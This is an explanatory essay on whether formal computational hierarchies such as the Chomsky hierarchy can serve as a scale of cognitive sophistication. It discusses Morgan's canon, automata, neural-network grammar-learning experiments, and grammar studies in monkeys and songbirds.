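# Formal computational hierarchies as a scale of cognitive sophistication for AI

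## Morgan's scale of faculties and the formal alternative

A computational hierarchy orders abstract machines by the problems they can solve. The linguist Noam Chomsky developed the best-known example in the 1950s to describe grammars. Researchers have since used it and similar hierarchies to compare the abilities of monkeys, songbirds, people and artificial neural networks. These hierarchies are attractive partly because psychologists have wanted such a scale for more than a century and have never agreed on one.

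The need for a scale of cognitive sophistication goes back to a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) published in the 1890s, now known as Morgan's canon: do not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will explain it. Applying the rule requires knowing which faculties are higher. Morgan based his ranking on evolution, but an AI system has no evolutionary history of the kind he had in mind.

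### The canon and its scale

Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, first published in 1894, told readers never to treat an action as "the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if they could attribute it to one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". By the 1903 edition he had become uneasy about the word "faculty", which suggested a mind divided into separate departments, and he offered a second version referring to higher and lower processes and describing the scale as one of "psychological evolution and development". He also added an exception, which allows a psychologist to explain a particular action by a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal uses it. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, compared four editions of the book and found that this added paragraph was the only change in the pages that set out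 the rule.

The usual illustration is a dog that opens a latched gate with its nose. Fitzpatrick recounts in *Against Morgan's Canon* that Morgan's contemporaries were quick to attribute such behavior to reason, as if the dog understood how a latch works. Morgan pointed out that the dog might have learned by trial and error, pushing about until the gate happened to open and, after enough repetitions, associating the push with the way out.

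Morgan never set the scale out as a list. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, finds three broad levels in his work, from lowest to highest: instinct, intelligence and reason. At the time, intelligence meant little more than learning from experience. Thomas infers a finer ordering from the sequence of Morgan's chapters, which move from association and memory, through the perception of relations and conceptual thought, to the question of whether animals reason. Morgan thought they probably did not. On Steward's reading, even instinct counted as mental because it implied some degree of consciousness, so later psychologists who used the canon to prefer mechanism to mind altogether took it further than Morgan did.

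They also tended to read the canon as a rule of simplicity, which would have made the scale unnecessary, since one could just count assumptions. Morgan had already rejected that reading. He granted that reason is often the simpler explanation of what an animal does, but replied that an earthquake would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than ages of running water. The canon therefore needs its scale, and Thomas concludes that the canon in its strict form is useless to psychologists until they agree on a hierarchy of processes. Morgan's friend George Romanes had proposed one, and Thomas proposed another in 1980, but neither won general acceptance.

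### Two premises from evolution

Morgan described three ways of comparing an animal's mind with a human one, rather than a single ladder with a rung for every species. In the "method of levels", each faculty has a fixed size, and a dog has all of the lowest faculty, some of the middle one and none of the highest. In the method of "uniform reduction", the dog has all three, reduced in the same ratio. In the "method of variation", each faculty can grow or shrink separately, so the dog may surpass a human in the lowest and fall short by different amounts in the others. Morgan thought this last method was the most probable, because natural selection should develop whichever faculties give an animal a decisive advantage in its own conditions of life. He also thought it was the hardest to apply.

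Morgan's case for the canon starts from the same evolutionary picture. If higher faculties evolve from lower ones, some of the higher ones may well not have appeared yet in a given animal, so nobody should assume them without good reason. Steward endorses the philosopher Elliott Sober's 1998 objection that a lower faculty is not necessarily the likelier cause of a given behaviour, even if the higher one evolved from it, because the lower may have withered as the higher developed.

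Sober has since come to view the argument more favorably. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree with the many philosophers who think it fatally flawed. They trace the argument to Morgan's assumptions that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. They mainly aim to show how the argument fits into Morgan's larger framework, and do not set out to defend the canon itself.

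The canon follows from these assumptions. When a lower faculty is enough to produce a behaviour, an animal with a higher faculty could produce it without using the higher one, because it would have the lower one too. The higher faculty therefore brings no new advantage for this task and cannot have evolved for it. So the behaviour gives an observer no reason to credit the animal with more than the lower faculty. Evidence for the higher faculty has to come from something that only the higher faculty makes possible.

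The argument depends heavily on the first assumption, nesting for short, which Sober's older objection threatens. If the lower faculty has withered, the animal may be using the higher one because it has no other. Nesting is still plausible in some cases. Fitzpatrick, for example, cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that an animal can reason about its own mental states only if it can already reason about the world.

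### Why a trained network is different

An artificial neural network is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs more closely match a set of examples or get a better score. Neither of Morgan's assumptions can be applied to such a system without further argument.

In animals, the nesting of faculties has at least some basis in evolution, because higher faculties developed in creatures that already relied on lower ones. A network trained on human writing has no such ancestors. Its training data mix proofs, recipes and tax advice, and training favours whatever weights reduce the error. Nothing in this process requires the network to learn first the skills a child would need first, or to learn them at all. It may therefore score high on a hard task while lacking an easier skill.

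The assumption about advantage looks more promising, since training also favours what improves performance. But natural selection also works against useless faculties, because brains consume food. Engineers usually fix a network's size before training starts, and they may provide more layers or memory than any training task needs. Apart from the mild penalty that some methods put on large weights, training does not discourage this spare capacity. A skill may also arise as a by-product of reducing average error over an enormous number of examples, rather than for a particular task. So if a lower process is enough to produce some output, that is weaker evidence against a higher process in a network than in Morgan's animals.

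Morgan might have declined to apply his scale to neural networks in any case, since he restricted his book to the higher vertebrates. He explained the restriction by comparing the psychologist to a chronometer that can interpret other timepieces only in terms of its own spring and balance-wheel. It may draw conclusions about other chronometers and, more cautiously, about rougher clocks of similar build, but it should hold back from interpreting a kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum. The kitchen clock stood for insects and other invertebrates, and a neural network is even less like a human brain than an ant's brain is.

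### Formal languages and the machines that recognise them

The theory of computation offers an ordering that does not refer to ancestry. Fitch and Friederici (2012) introduce the relevant part of the theory to psychologists and biologists in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A formal language is any set of strings, and a grammar is a finite set of rules that specifies which strings are in the set. These rules do not involve meaning, so a grammar can admit "cat" and exclude "katze" without containing anything about felines. A machine recognises a language if it can tell strings in the language from strings outside it, and the theory ranks languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them.

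The weakest machine in the scheme is the finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It begins in a particular state and reads the string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol alone determine the next state. If it finishes in an accepting state, the string belongs to the language.

A finite-state automaton can recognise the language $(AB)^n$, which consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Three states are enough: "expecting an A", "expecting a B" and "gone wrong". The automaton starts in the first state and accepts if it ends there (so the empty string counts as n = 0). Distance between symbols is not an obstacle in itself. A finite-state automaton can check that a string begins and ends with an A however many Bs lie between, because it can stay in one state while it reads the Bs.

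A finite automaton cannot recognise $A^nB^n$, the language of strings in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs, such as AB, AABB and AAABBB. Suppose an automaton with k states did recognise it. There are k + 1 runs of As with lengths from 1 to k + 1, so two runs of different lengths, i and j, must leave the automaton in the same state. After either run, it will respond identically to whatever follows. Since it accepts $A^iB^i$, it must also accept $A^jB^i$, which is not in the language.

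Since this holds for every k, no fixed number of states is enough. The machine has to keep a different record for each possible number of As, and that number has no upper limit. The memory needed grows slowly, because counting a million As in binary takes only about twenty digits. The proof depends on strings having no maximum length. If n is at most 50, a finite-state automaton with about a hundred states can handle every case.

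Chomsky's hierarchy has four levels, each with its own type of machine.

| Class of language | Machine | Memory besides the fixed states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state automaton | None | $(AB)^n$ |
| Context-free | Stack machine, or pushdown automaton | A stack | $A^nB^n$ |
| Context-sensitive | Linear-bounded automaton | A tape as long as the input | $A^nB^nC^n$ |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | A tape without limit | Programs that eventually halt |

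A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out, like a pile of cafeteria trays. For $A^nB^n$, the machine adds an item for every A, removes one for every B, and accepts if the last B removes the last item. This method fails for $A^nB^nC^n$ (ABC, AABBCC and so on) because checking the Bs empties the stack, leaving no record to check the Cs against. This is only the intuition, and a full proof has to rule out cleverer uses of the stack.

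A linear-bounded automaton can move back and forth over its tape and rewrite what is there, but the tape is no longer than the input (some textbooks allow a fixed multiple of that length). It recognizes $A^nB^nC^n$ by crossing off one A, one B and one C on each sweep and accepting if all three run out together. A Turing machine works the same way but has no limit on its tape. Fitch and Friederici note that computer scientists use the Turing machine to define what is computable.

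At this top level, recognition is weaker. A Turing machine can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but if the program never stops, the check runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine gives a correct yes or no for every program. A linear-bounded automaton cannot recognise the set of halting programs even in the weaker sense. Its limited tape has only finitely many possible configurations, so one can always work out whether it will accept a given input. If it recognised the halting programs, this would provide the yes-or-no test Turing proved impossible.

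Fitch and Friederici call everything above the first row of the table supra-regular. Chomsky wanted to use the hierarchy to locate human language. Most researchers in the field now place natural languages slightly above the context-free level.

The classes are nested by construction. A stack machine that ignores its stack is a finite-state automaton, and a machine with a rewritable tape can use the tape as a stack. Whatever a machine of one class can recognise, some machine of the next class can recognise too, but not every machine of that class can. For example, a stack machine for $A^nB^n$ will reject ABAB, which a simple automaton for $(AB)^n$ accepts. Fitch and Friederici similarly warn that a finite-state automaton with one state per entry can capture the Manhattan phone book, because it is a finite list, but no human could learn it. Likewise, an animal that succeeds at several finite-state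 tasks has not shown that it could learn every finite-state grammar.

### Neural networks in outline

Neural networks do not fall outside this classification. Fitch and Friederici point out that they are automata, like any other well-defined computing system. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step, rather as a finite-state automaton does, except that the state is a long list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current large language models, takes in all the items of its input together and passes them through a stack of layers, in each of which every position can draw on information from other positions. (This "stack" is just a pile of layers and has nothing to do with the memory of a stack machine.)

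For a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each run through the model's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the model adds to the text before running again. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that the model writes and reads back before it answers. This gives it more forward passes and a place to keep partial results. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, computer scientists often rank transformers by the serial steps a computation needs instead of by type of automaton.

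### Four questions for a substitute scale

Fitch and Friederici claim only that the hierarchy is one useful dimension, and they expect neuroscience to eventually find better ones. Using it to replace Morgan's scale is more ambitious, and four questions serve here as tests of that use. The questions are not Morgan's, but each concerns something his scale assumed or left open.

Morgan's canon requires that, in the system under study, the higher level include the lower. Showing that one class of machines contains another is not enough if a given network can belong to the larger class and still fail at tasks that belong to the smaller.

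Some pairs of systems may also be impossible to rank. On a ladder, one of any two rungs is always above the other, but Morgan's method of variation already allowed for a dog and a human being to each be ahead in something. Similarly, two types of network might each recognise a language that the other cannot, in which case neither would be higher.

A formal order might pass both tests and still have little to do with psychology, so it matters whether it matches what Morgan called higher. Morgan ranked levels of mind, whereas formal languages leave out even meaning. People find chess harder than driving a car, but, as Fitch and Friederici observe, programmers had machines that played strong chess when they still had none that could drive adequately. Even a very simple device can also reach the top of the formal hierarchy. Steward quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that a Turing machine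 needs only two kinds of pebble and an endless roll of lavatory paper.

Correct answers alone cannot prove that a real system is supra-regular, because every experiment uses a finite number of strings, and a large enough finite-state automaton could list the right answers to all of them. Experimenters can look for further evidence by testing the system on strings longer than any it has met before, or by studying the pattern of its errors. They can also inspect the internals of a neural network, which was not at first possible with Morgan's chronometer, although having all the weights is far from knowing what procedure the network carries out.

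## A proposal to rank nervous systems by type of automaton

The most direct attempt to use the hierarchy of automata as a scale for minds began with anatomy rather than mathematics. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein wanted to compare the brains of jellyfish, worms, insects and people without deciding which mental abilities matter most, so they sorted nervous systems by how information moves through them. Klein and Barron then proposed placing such systems on the hierarchy, and in 2025 all three and two colleagues tested part of the idea on artificial neural networks.

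### Five kinds of nervous system

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a few "major transitions" in the history of life, such as the move from single cells to many-celled bodies, each of which changed what could evolve afterwards. Several authors have since drawn up similar lists for the mind, usually of abilities such as imagination or language. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Barron, Halina and Klein object that these lists tend to favour whatever makes humans look special. They also point out that an ability's benefits to distant descendants cannot explain why it evolved.

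They look instead for changes in "computational architecture", meaning the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow available to a nervous system. Control flow is the order in which a system carries out its steps and the route information takes between them. They find five architectures in living animals.

A hydra has a *decentralised* architecture. Its nerve net has no brain and links sensing to movement locally. This is enough for habituation, and sea anemones, which have the same kind of system, can apparently learn simple associations. Flatworms and nematodes have a *centralised* architecture, in which a cluster of neurons in the head gathers signals from the senses and sends out commands. The system is feed-forward, meaning that information flows mostly from sensing to movement. It can combine several senses and learn that a signal matters only in a certain context.

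Insects have a *recurrent* architecture, in which later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones. A signal can therefore persist after its cause has gone, and the insect can learn how two events separated in time are related. In the *laminated* architecture of vertebrates and cephalopods, several recurrent subsystems run in parallel and interact. For example, one set of loops in a mammal's brain helps select a goal while another refines the movement toward it. Humans add *reflection*, a term from computer science for a program's ability to inspect and change its own code. A reflective brain can represent its own control flow and alter it to suit a task.

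Barron and colleagues think economy drove most of these changes. A recurrent network can send a signal round the same circuit several times where a feed-forward network would need extra layers, which saves tissue but takes more time. The first animals with the new wiring may have done nothing new with it, and the new abilities came later. Barron and colleagues present this as a possible account of the transitions, since brains do not fossilise.

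They call the series "cumulative but not progressive", meaning that each architecture depends on earlier ones but none is better in general. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a central brain creates a bottleneck that a nerve net lacks. They describe the result as a tree rather than a stack with humans at the top, so they would not accept the series as a ranking of higher and lower minds in Morgan's sense.

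### From wiring to automata

In *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata*, Klein and Barron (2024) model a transition by where a system's "effective computational architecture" falls on the hierarchy. To match a nervous system's wiring to a type of automaton, they draw on research that connects artificial neural networks to classes of formal language.

Without the word "effective", the hierarchy would put almost all nervous systems in the same class. A physical nervous system has a finite number of parts and limited precision, so those of a hydra and a human are both, strictly speaking, finite-state automata. If they are instead idealised as recurrent networks whose internal numbers have unlimited precision, such networks can simulate a Turing machine, which would put even an insect in the top class. "Effective" presumably refers to what a system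 can do, and learn to do, with the neurons, energy and time it actually has. This reading fits the later experiment in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, where Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) stress that their results concern what networks can learn in finite time as well as what they can do in principle.

The blog post *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, by a developer of the SymSeqBench tools for studying sequence learning, summarises how Klein and Barron match the transitions to the hierarchy. According to the post, nerve nets and central brains are both finite-state, and centralisation only makes processing faster and better coordinated. If the summary is right, a scale made only of automata could not separate a hydra's nerve net from a flatworm's central brain. In the later transitions, recurrence adds memory over time, lamination adds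 hierarchical processing, and reflection adds self-monitoring and recursive thought, but the post does not assign a class of automaton to any of these.

The formal theory is most useful for understanding recurrence. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, so it can classify strings only up to some maximum length, while a recurrent network can carry its state forward through a string of any length.

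### A test on artificial networks

Voudouris and colleagues compared feed-forward, recurrent and laminated networks, which correspond to three of the five architectures. Each network had 32 to 512 neurons in one to three hidden layers and had to tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The feed-forward networks received each string whole. The recurrent networks received it through a window that moved one letter at a time, and the researchers varied its width from one letter to all twelve.

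Some of the recurrent networks were plain, and others used gated recurrent units, whose adjustable gates control how much of the previous state carries over to the next step. To imitate lamination, the researchers split the hidden layers of some networks into two channels that met only in the final layer.

Each string was 12 letters long and used a six-letter alphabet. The researchers generated 500 grammatical and 500 ungrammatical strings, trained the networks on 800 and tested them on the other 200, although the methods section gives the split as 70 to 30. They used seven types of grammar because they divided the regular languages into five classes. The table lists the types from lowest to highest, with the percentage of test strings each kind of network classified correctly. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that holds network size, depth and other features constant.

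| Type of grammar | What makes a string grammatical | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | It has only permitted short sequences | 96.49 | 95.52 | 97.81 |
| Locally testable | It also has certain required sequences | 91.20 | 88.12 | 93.20 |
| Threshold testable | These occur a limited number of times | 92.53 | 89.16 | 93.74 |
| Threshold testable with order | These also occur in a set order | 92.72 | 90.33 | 93.38 |
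| Monadic second-order | A sequence repeats a number of times divisible by 2 (or by 3) | 86.83 | 87.11 | 89.63 |
| Context-free | The second half mirrors, repeats or pairs with the first | 92.53 | 91.59 | 95.46 |
| Context-sensitive | Three equal parts pair up letter by letter | 92.77 | 93.23 | 96.50 |

The gated networks did best on every type of grammar. Their lead over the feed-forward networks was 1.32 percentage points on the strictly local grammars and 3.73 on the context-sensitive ones, though it did not grow steadily and was smallest, at 0.66, on the fourth type. Voudouris and colleagues see this as evidence of a qualitative transition. The lead is statistically solid, but a gap of less than four points is much smaller than the difference between classes in the formal theory, where one machine can do something that the other cannot do at all.

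The plain recurrent networks scored lower than the feed-forward ones on five of the seven grammar types. Voudouris and colleagues write that they also did worse on the context-sensitive grammars, but the printed scores there are slightly higher for the recurrent networks. The researchers blame unstable training and liken the difficulty to the barrier between two stages of a major transition, which a lineage finds hard to cross. This complicates their main result, because the clear advantage came from recurrence with gates, while feedback loops alone more often lowered performance. The result also fits poorly with nesting, since networks with the supposedly more powerful wiring did worse on some of the easiest grammars.

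The scores also do not fall as the grammars get higher in the hierarchy. All three kinds of network did better on the context-sensitive grammars than on the locally testable ones near the bottom, and did worst on a regular type, the monadic second-order grammars. To pass one version of that test, a network had to accept *abababababab*, which has six repeats of *ab*, and reject *abcdabcdabcd*, which has three repeats of *abcd*.

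The fixed length of the strings explains much of this. In the context-sensitive strings, the letter in position 1 determined which letters could stand in position 5, and that letter determined which could stand in position 9. The same rule linked positions 2, 6 and 10, and so on. A window five letters wide has linked letters at its ends, so a network can judge the string by checking whether the first letter allows the last. In the context-free strings, the linked letters were six places apart, so a network could make the same check with a window of seven. The recurrent networks had their best average scores on these two types with windows of five and seven letters, respectively.

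Strings with paired letters were even easier to classify, because every pair in an ungrammatical string came from the forbidden set, so a single pair could be enough to identify it. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that checking the ends of a window is a finite-state strategy that works for strings of fixed length. A network that uses this strategy needs no stack, so its success on a "context-sensitive" grammar is not evidence that it has memory like a linear-bounded automaton's. The researchers did not test whether the networks could generalise to longer strings, and they give this as a likely reason why their ranking of gated and plain networks differs from an earlier one.

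Narrow windows helped on the simpler grammars, and wide windows helped on the three hardest types. A recurrent network that read all twelve letters at once did no better than a feed-forward network. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that recurrence lets a network handle a wider range of inputs, since it can read a string whole or in pieces.

Lamination brought no overall advantage. It lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.54 points on the three hardest types of grammar and made little difference on the rest. Feed-forward networks gained 0.08 points from it, while plain recurrent networks lost 0.86 and gated ones 0.07. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that lamination may still help animals, either with some further mechanism to coordinate the channels or in other tasks, such as learning a song or making a tool. Their artificial version also gave the parallel subsystems little chance to interact, because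 the two channels met only at the last layer. Barron and colleagues had treated that interaction as essential.

### Nested stacks and a plant that counts

In *Toward the quantification of cognition*, Granger (2020) uses the same formal tools and makes the bolder claim that the human mind is a "nested-stack" automaton. Its stack can store other stacks, which makes it stronger than an ordinary stack machine but weaker than a linear-bounded automaton. This fits the usual view that natural languages sit slightly above the context-free level. Granger interprets the studies of animal calls as showing nothing above that level.

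The hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, replays recent sequences of activity both forwards and backwards, somewhat as a machine might put items on a stack and take them off again. The neocortex is larger relative to the hippocampus in larger primate brains, with about 41 times its volume in a baboon, 77 times in a chimpanzee and 98 times in a human. Granger proposes that the human cortex became large enough to take over part of the storage and nest one stack inside another. This hypothesis rests largely on the resemblance between replay and a stack, and it is not obvious from these ratios why a new class of machine should appear somewhere between 77 and 98.

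Going from syntax to the whole mind is also a large step. Granger supports it by observing that counting, language, mental time travel and the human form of mind-reading seem to occur together in one species, which suggests a common source. But they could occur together for other reasons, and nobody has determined which class of automaton mental time travel requires.

A person's rank on this scale depends on the tools available to them. Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a schoolchild can do it with pencil and paper. Granger treats the pencil and paper as added memory, which changes what kind of machine the person is. This would complicate any attempt to give a system one fixed place on the hierarchy.

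Baravalle (2024), in *How (not) to Talk to a Plant*, uses automata to model organisms that have no nervous system. Touching the hairs of a Venus flytrap produces electrical pulses. One pulse has no visible effect, but a second within about 30 seconds closes the trap. Baravalle writes 1 for a pulse and 0 for its absence, and models the plant as an automaton with three states: no pulse so far, one pulse, and closed. *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves after a single pulse, needs only two states. Baravalle therefore places the flytrap at the threshold-testable level, which involves counting, and *Mimosa* at the strictly local level.

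The flytrap's rank depends on how the observer writes down its inputs. Baravalle assumes that a 0 resets the flytrap, so the trap closes whenever the sequence 11 occurs. By the definitions in the table, a grammar that requires a certain sequence is locally testable, so the flytrap does not need to count. *Mimosa* has the same rank, because it requires a 1. The two plants would then differ only in the length of the sequence they respond to. If a 0 were just a pause that left the first pulse in memory, the flytrap would have to count to two.

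### What the ordering owes to evolution

The classes of automaton do not depend on ancestry, so Voudouris and colleagues could compare networks that had no evolutionary history. They trained each network separately and did not derive the laminated networks from plain ones.

Barron and colleagues took the order of the five architectures from comparative anatomy, and they call it cumulative because each type of brain evolved by building on earlier ones. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, classes their explanation as one based on natural selection, in particular on the immediate advantage of saving energy. At present, the formal hierarchy clearly supports only the step to recurrence. It apparently does not distinguish the first two architectures, the fourth showed no benefit in the experiment, and nobody has tested the fifth in this way.

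The evolutionary part of the argument does not hold for artificial systems. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the research, presents the five types as a way to compare intelligences across the tree of life and AI. Science in Public's 2023 press release, *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, said that AI still had a long way to go before it could join the list. Yet Barron and colleagues note that classical computers already have reflection, the mark of the human architecture, because they store their programs in memory that those programs can rewrite. Computers did not evolve reflection through earlier stages such as a nerve net and an insect brain, so having it is no evidence that they also have the features of the lower types.

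### Grammar learning as a stand-in for cognition

Voudouris and colleagues treat grammars as representatives of a more general hierarchy of problems. They chose grammars because computer scientists can state exactly how complex a grammar is. The choice has some merit. The psychologist Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that speech, movement and much else depend on putting steps in the right order, and a grammar describes an order precisely.

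But Barron and colleagues explain their five architectures mostly through abilities such as coordinating a large body, combining sight with smell and fine-tuning a movement, which are not obviously problems of accepting or rejecting strings. Lamination may have failed in the experiment because sorting strings does not use it. Voudouris and colleagues add that simple grammars may capture much of the complexity in natural stimuli, in which case many animals would gain nothing from a more powerful architecture.

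Human performance does not follow the hierarchy closely either. In *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020) taught each of 56 people one of four grammars: two regular, one context-free and one context-sensitive. After seeing at most a few hundred examples, people learned to classify strings better than chance on all four. Alamia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people learned grammars equally well whatever their level, and conclude that the hierarchy may reflect some form of computational complexity but not cognitive complexity. The strings were short, like those of Voudouris and colleagues, so participants may not have needed the memory that the higher classes require.

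Alamia and colleagues also used a different pattern for the top level, context-sensitive strings. The second half kept the order of the first but replaced each letter with its fixed partner. Voudouris and colleagues classify a repeated half as context-free. Alamia and colleagues are closer to the standard theory, because a stack returns letters in reverse order, which suits mirroring but not copying. Researchers can therefore give almost the same task in two experiments and report the results as evidence about different levels.

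Baravalle raises a more basic difficulty. Researchers who infer an ape's or a bird's sophistication from the class of automaton it resembles already have other grounds for thinking the animal has a mind, but they have no such agreed grounds for plants. Baravalle argues that automaton class cannot provide them, because if it could, a pocket calculator would count as a cognitive agent.

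## Grammar experiments on monkeys, songbirds and crows

Researchers began to rank animals by grammar in 2004, when the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch and the psychologist Marc Hauser used the Chomsky hierarchy to compare monkeys with people. Others have since reported supra-regular abilities in starlings, macaques, baboons and crows. Critics have answered nearly all of these reports with the objection Morgan wanted psychologists to raise, that the animals could have done as well with a simpler method.

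### A scale for monkeys and people

Fitch and Hauser needed a way to describe syntax that worked for subjects that cannot speak. Linguists had several detailed theories of human grammar, but these disagreed with one another and applied only to language. *Universal Grammar and Biological Variation* (Benítez-Burraco and Boeckx, 2014) explains that the hierarchy let Fitch and Hauser avoid these disputes. Its classes apply to syllables, birdsong and shapes on a screen alike.

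Their subjects were cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. The strings were spoken syllables, with one category in a woman's voice and the other in a man's. Some strings followed $(AB)^n$, with the voices alternating, and others followed $A^nB^n$, with two or three syllables in one voice and then the same number in the other. The monkeys received no training or reward. They heard examples of one pattern, and the researchers then watched how they reacted to new strings that kept or broke it.

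College students learned both patterns. The tamarins noticed violations of the alternating pattern, $(AB)^n$, but not of $A^nB^n$. Since their success with $(AB)^n$ showed that the method could detect learning, Fitch and Hauser concluded that the monkeys could not learn the supra-regular grammar.

In a commentary in the same issue of the journal, the psychologist David Premack wrote that tamarins were not capable of recursion, the embedding of a structure inside another of the same kind. Fitch and Friederici point out that the original paper never mentioned recursion. A counter that adds one for each A and subtracts one for each B will recognise $A^nB^n$ without embedding anything. The confusion has lasted, and several later papers on birds and apes have "recursion" or "recursive" in their titles.

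The tamarins' success, like their failure, is open to question. Miyagawa (2021), in *Revisiting Fitch and Hauser's Observation That Tamarin Monkeys Can Learn Combinations*, argues that they may have learned only to handle pairs. Wild putty-nosed monkeys, for example, combine two alarm calls into a longer message by making some number of "pyows" and then some number of "hacks", never returning to a pyow after a hack. Miyagawa thinks this two-compartment structure does not deserve to be called a finite-state grammar. Formally, "some pyows, then some hacks" is a regular language, so the objection does not remove the monkeys from the hierarchy. But it does show how coarse the label "finite-state" is, since it would apply both to a species that can manage only two-part sequences and to one that could learn an automaton with hundreds of states.

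### Fitch's hypothesis

Fitch later generalized the contrast between tamarins and students into a conjecture. As Baravalle explains, the conjecture is that most structures in human language require a context-free grammar, and that non-human organisms find supra-regular languages difficult or impossible to process. Fitch calls the second claim the dendrophilia hypothesis, from the Greek for a love of trees, because linguists draw sentence structure as a branching tree. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that no non-human animal can learn any supra-regular language, however long it trains.

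Evidence that animals are limited to finite-state patterns also comes from species other than tamarins. According to Fitch and Friederici, many vertebrates can count exactly up to four or five, but most species tested seem unable to count two groups in a row and compare them. The species tested also have trouble with mirror symmetry as a general idea, sometimes even after training, and detecting it in strings of any length takes at least a context-free grammar. *Artificial Grammar Learning Capabilities in an Abstract Visual Task* cites studies in which pigeons, chimpanzees and keas (large parrots from New Zealand) handled visual patterns at the finite-state level but showed no sign of processing beyond it.

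People also learn $A^nB^n$ much faster, just from hearing examples, while most of the animal experiments have needed tens of thousands of rewarded trials over months or years. This difference is better evidence that animals find the grammar difficult than that they cannot learn it, and one convincing success would refute the claim that no animal can.

### Starlings and finches

Starlings were the first candidates. In *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006) built strings from starling song, using eight rattles as the As and eight warbles as the Bs. Nine of the eleven starlings they trained learned to tell AABB from ABAB. Those birds then accepted longer strings of the form $A^nB^n$ and rejected strings with unequal numbers of As and Bs.

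Van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, repeated the training with eight zebra finches. The finches also learned to tell the two patterns apart, even with new examples of the same kinds of sound. When the researchers switched to kinds of sound that the birds had never heard in training, seven of the eight failed, which suggests that they had learned about particular sounds and not about the pattern. The eighth bird must have had a more abstract rule, but further tests showed that a rule simpler than $A^nB^n$ could explain its choices too.

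This work also raised doubts about averaging results across birds. Suppose one bird accepts any string that begins with two As and another accepts any string that ends with two Bs. Both accept AAABBB, but only the first accepts AAAB and only the second accepts ABBB. Together they accept the correct string every time and each incorrect string half the time. Their average scores would suggest an imperfect grasp of $A^nB^n$, although neither bird compares the number of As with the number of Bs. Van Heijningen and colleagues argued that the starlings might also have succeeded with a mixture of such rules. Fitch and Friederici called the question open.

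In 2011 Kentaro Abe and Dai Watanabe reported that Bengalese finches learn $A^nB^n$ by hearing it, without rewards. The birds chirped differently at strings that fitted the pattern, including strings longer than those they had heard. But the researchers apparently never played strings with unequal numbers of As and Bs, so the finches may have learned only that the As come first.

### How to pass without the grammar

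Different rules can produce the same score on the starling task. A subject that has learned to accept AABB and reject ABAB might be counting the As and Bs and comparing the totals. It might be listening for a repeat, since AABB contains AA and BB while ABAB contains neither. Or it might respond only to the last two sounds. The table compares these rules and a few others on further test strings.

| Rule | AABB | ABAB | BAAB | AAAABBBB | AABBB | AABBBB |
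|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first, equal numbers ($A^nB^n$) | accept | reject | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Contains a repeat | accept | reject | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Ends in BB | accept | reject | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| As first, any numbers | accept | reject | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| As first, even length | accept | reject | reject | accept | reject | accept |
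| Only AB, AABB and AAABBB | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| As first, equal numbers up to four | accept | reject | reject | accept | reject | reject |

Only the first of these rules is supra-regular. A subject using any of the seven would pass the original test, but each further string rules out some of them. BAAB detects a subject that listens for repeats, and a longer string, AAAABBBB, detects one that has memorised short examples. AABBB detects a subject that listens only to the ending, but not one that checks for an even length. Rogers and Hauser make this last point in *The Use of Formal Language Theory in Studies of Artificial Language Learning* and recommend also testing AABBBB, which has an even length but unequal numbers of As and Bs.

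The rule "equal numbers up to four" gives the same answers as $A^nB^n$ in every column. A finite-state automaton can follow it with ten states: five to record how many As it has read (from none to four), four to record how many Bs are still to come (from three to none), and one for strings that have broken the rule. An experimenter could test for this rule with five As followed by five Bs, but then "equal numbers up to five", which needs two more states, would fit the results.

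For any finite list of test strings, it is easy to build a finite-state automaton that classifies every string correctly. The automaton has one state for every beginning that occurs in the list (the empty string, A, AA, AAB and so on), and each new symbol moves it to the state for the longer beginning. The accepting states are the ones it reaches at the end of strings that belong to the language. For the six strings in the table, this automaton needs twenty states, plus one for anything not on the list.

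Anyone who applied Morgan's canon literally, with the Chomsky hierarchy as the scale, could never credit an animal with a supra-regular process, because a lower process would always explain the results. The same would be true of people, whose memories are also finite.

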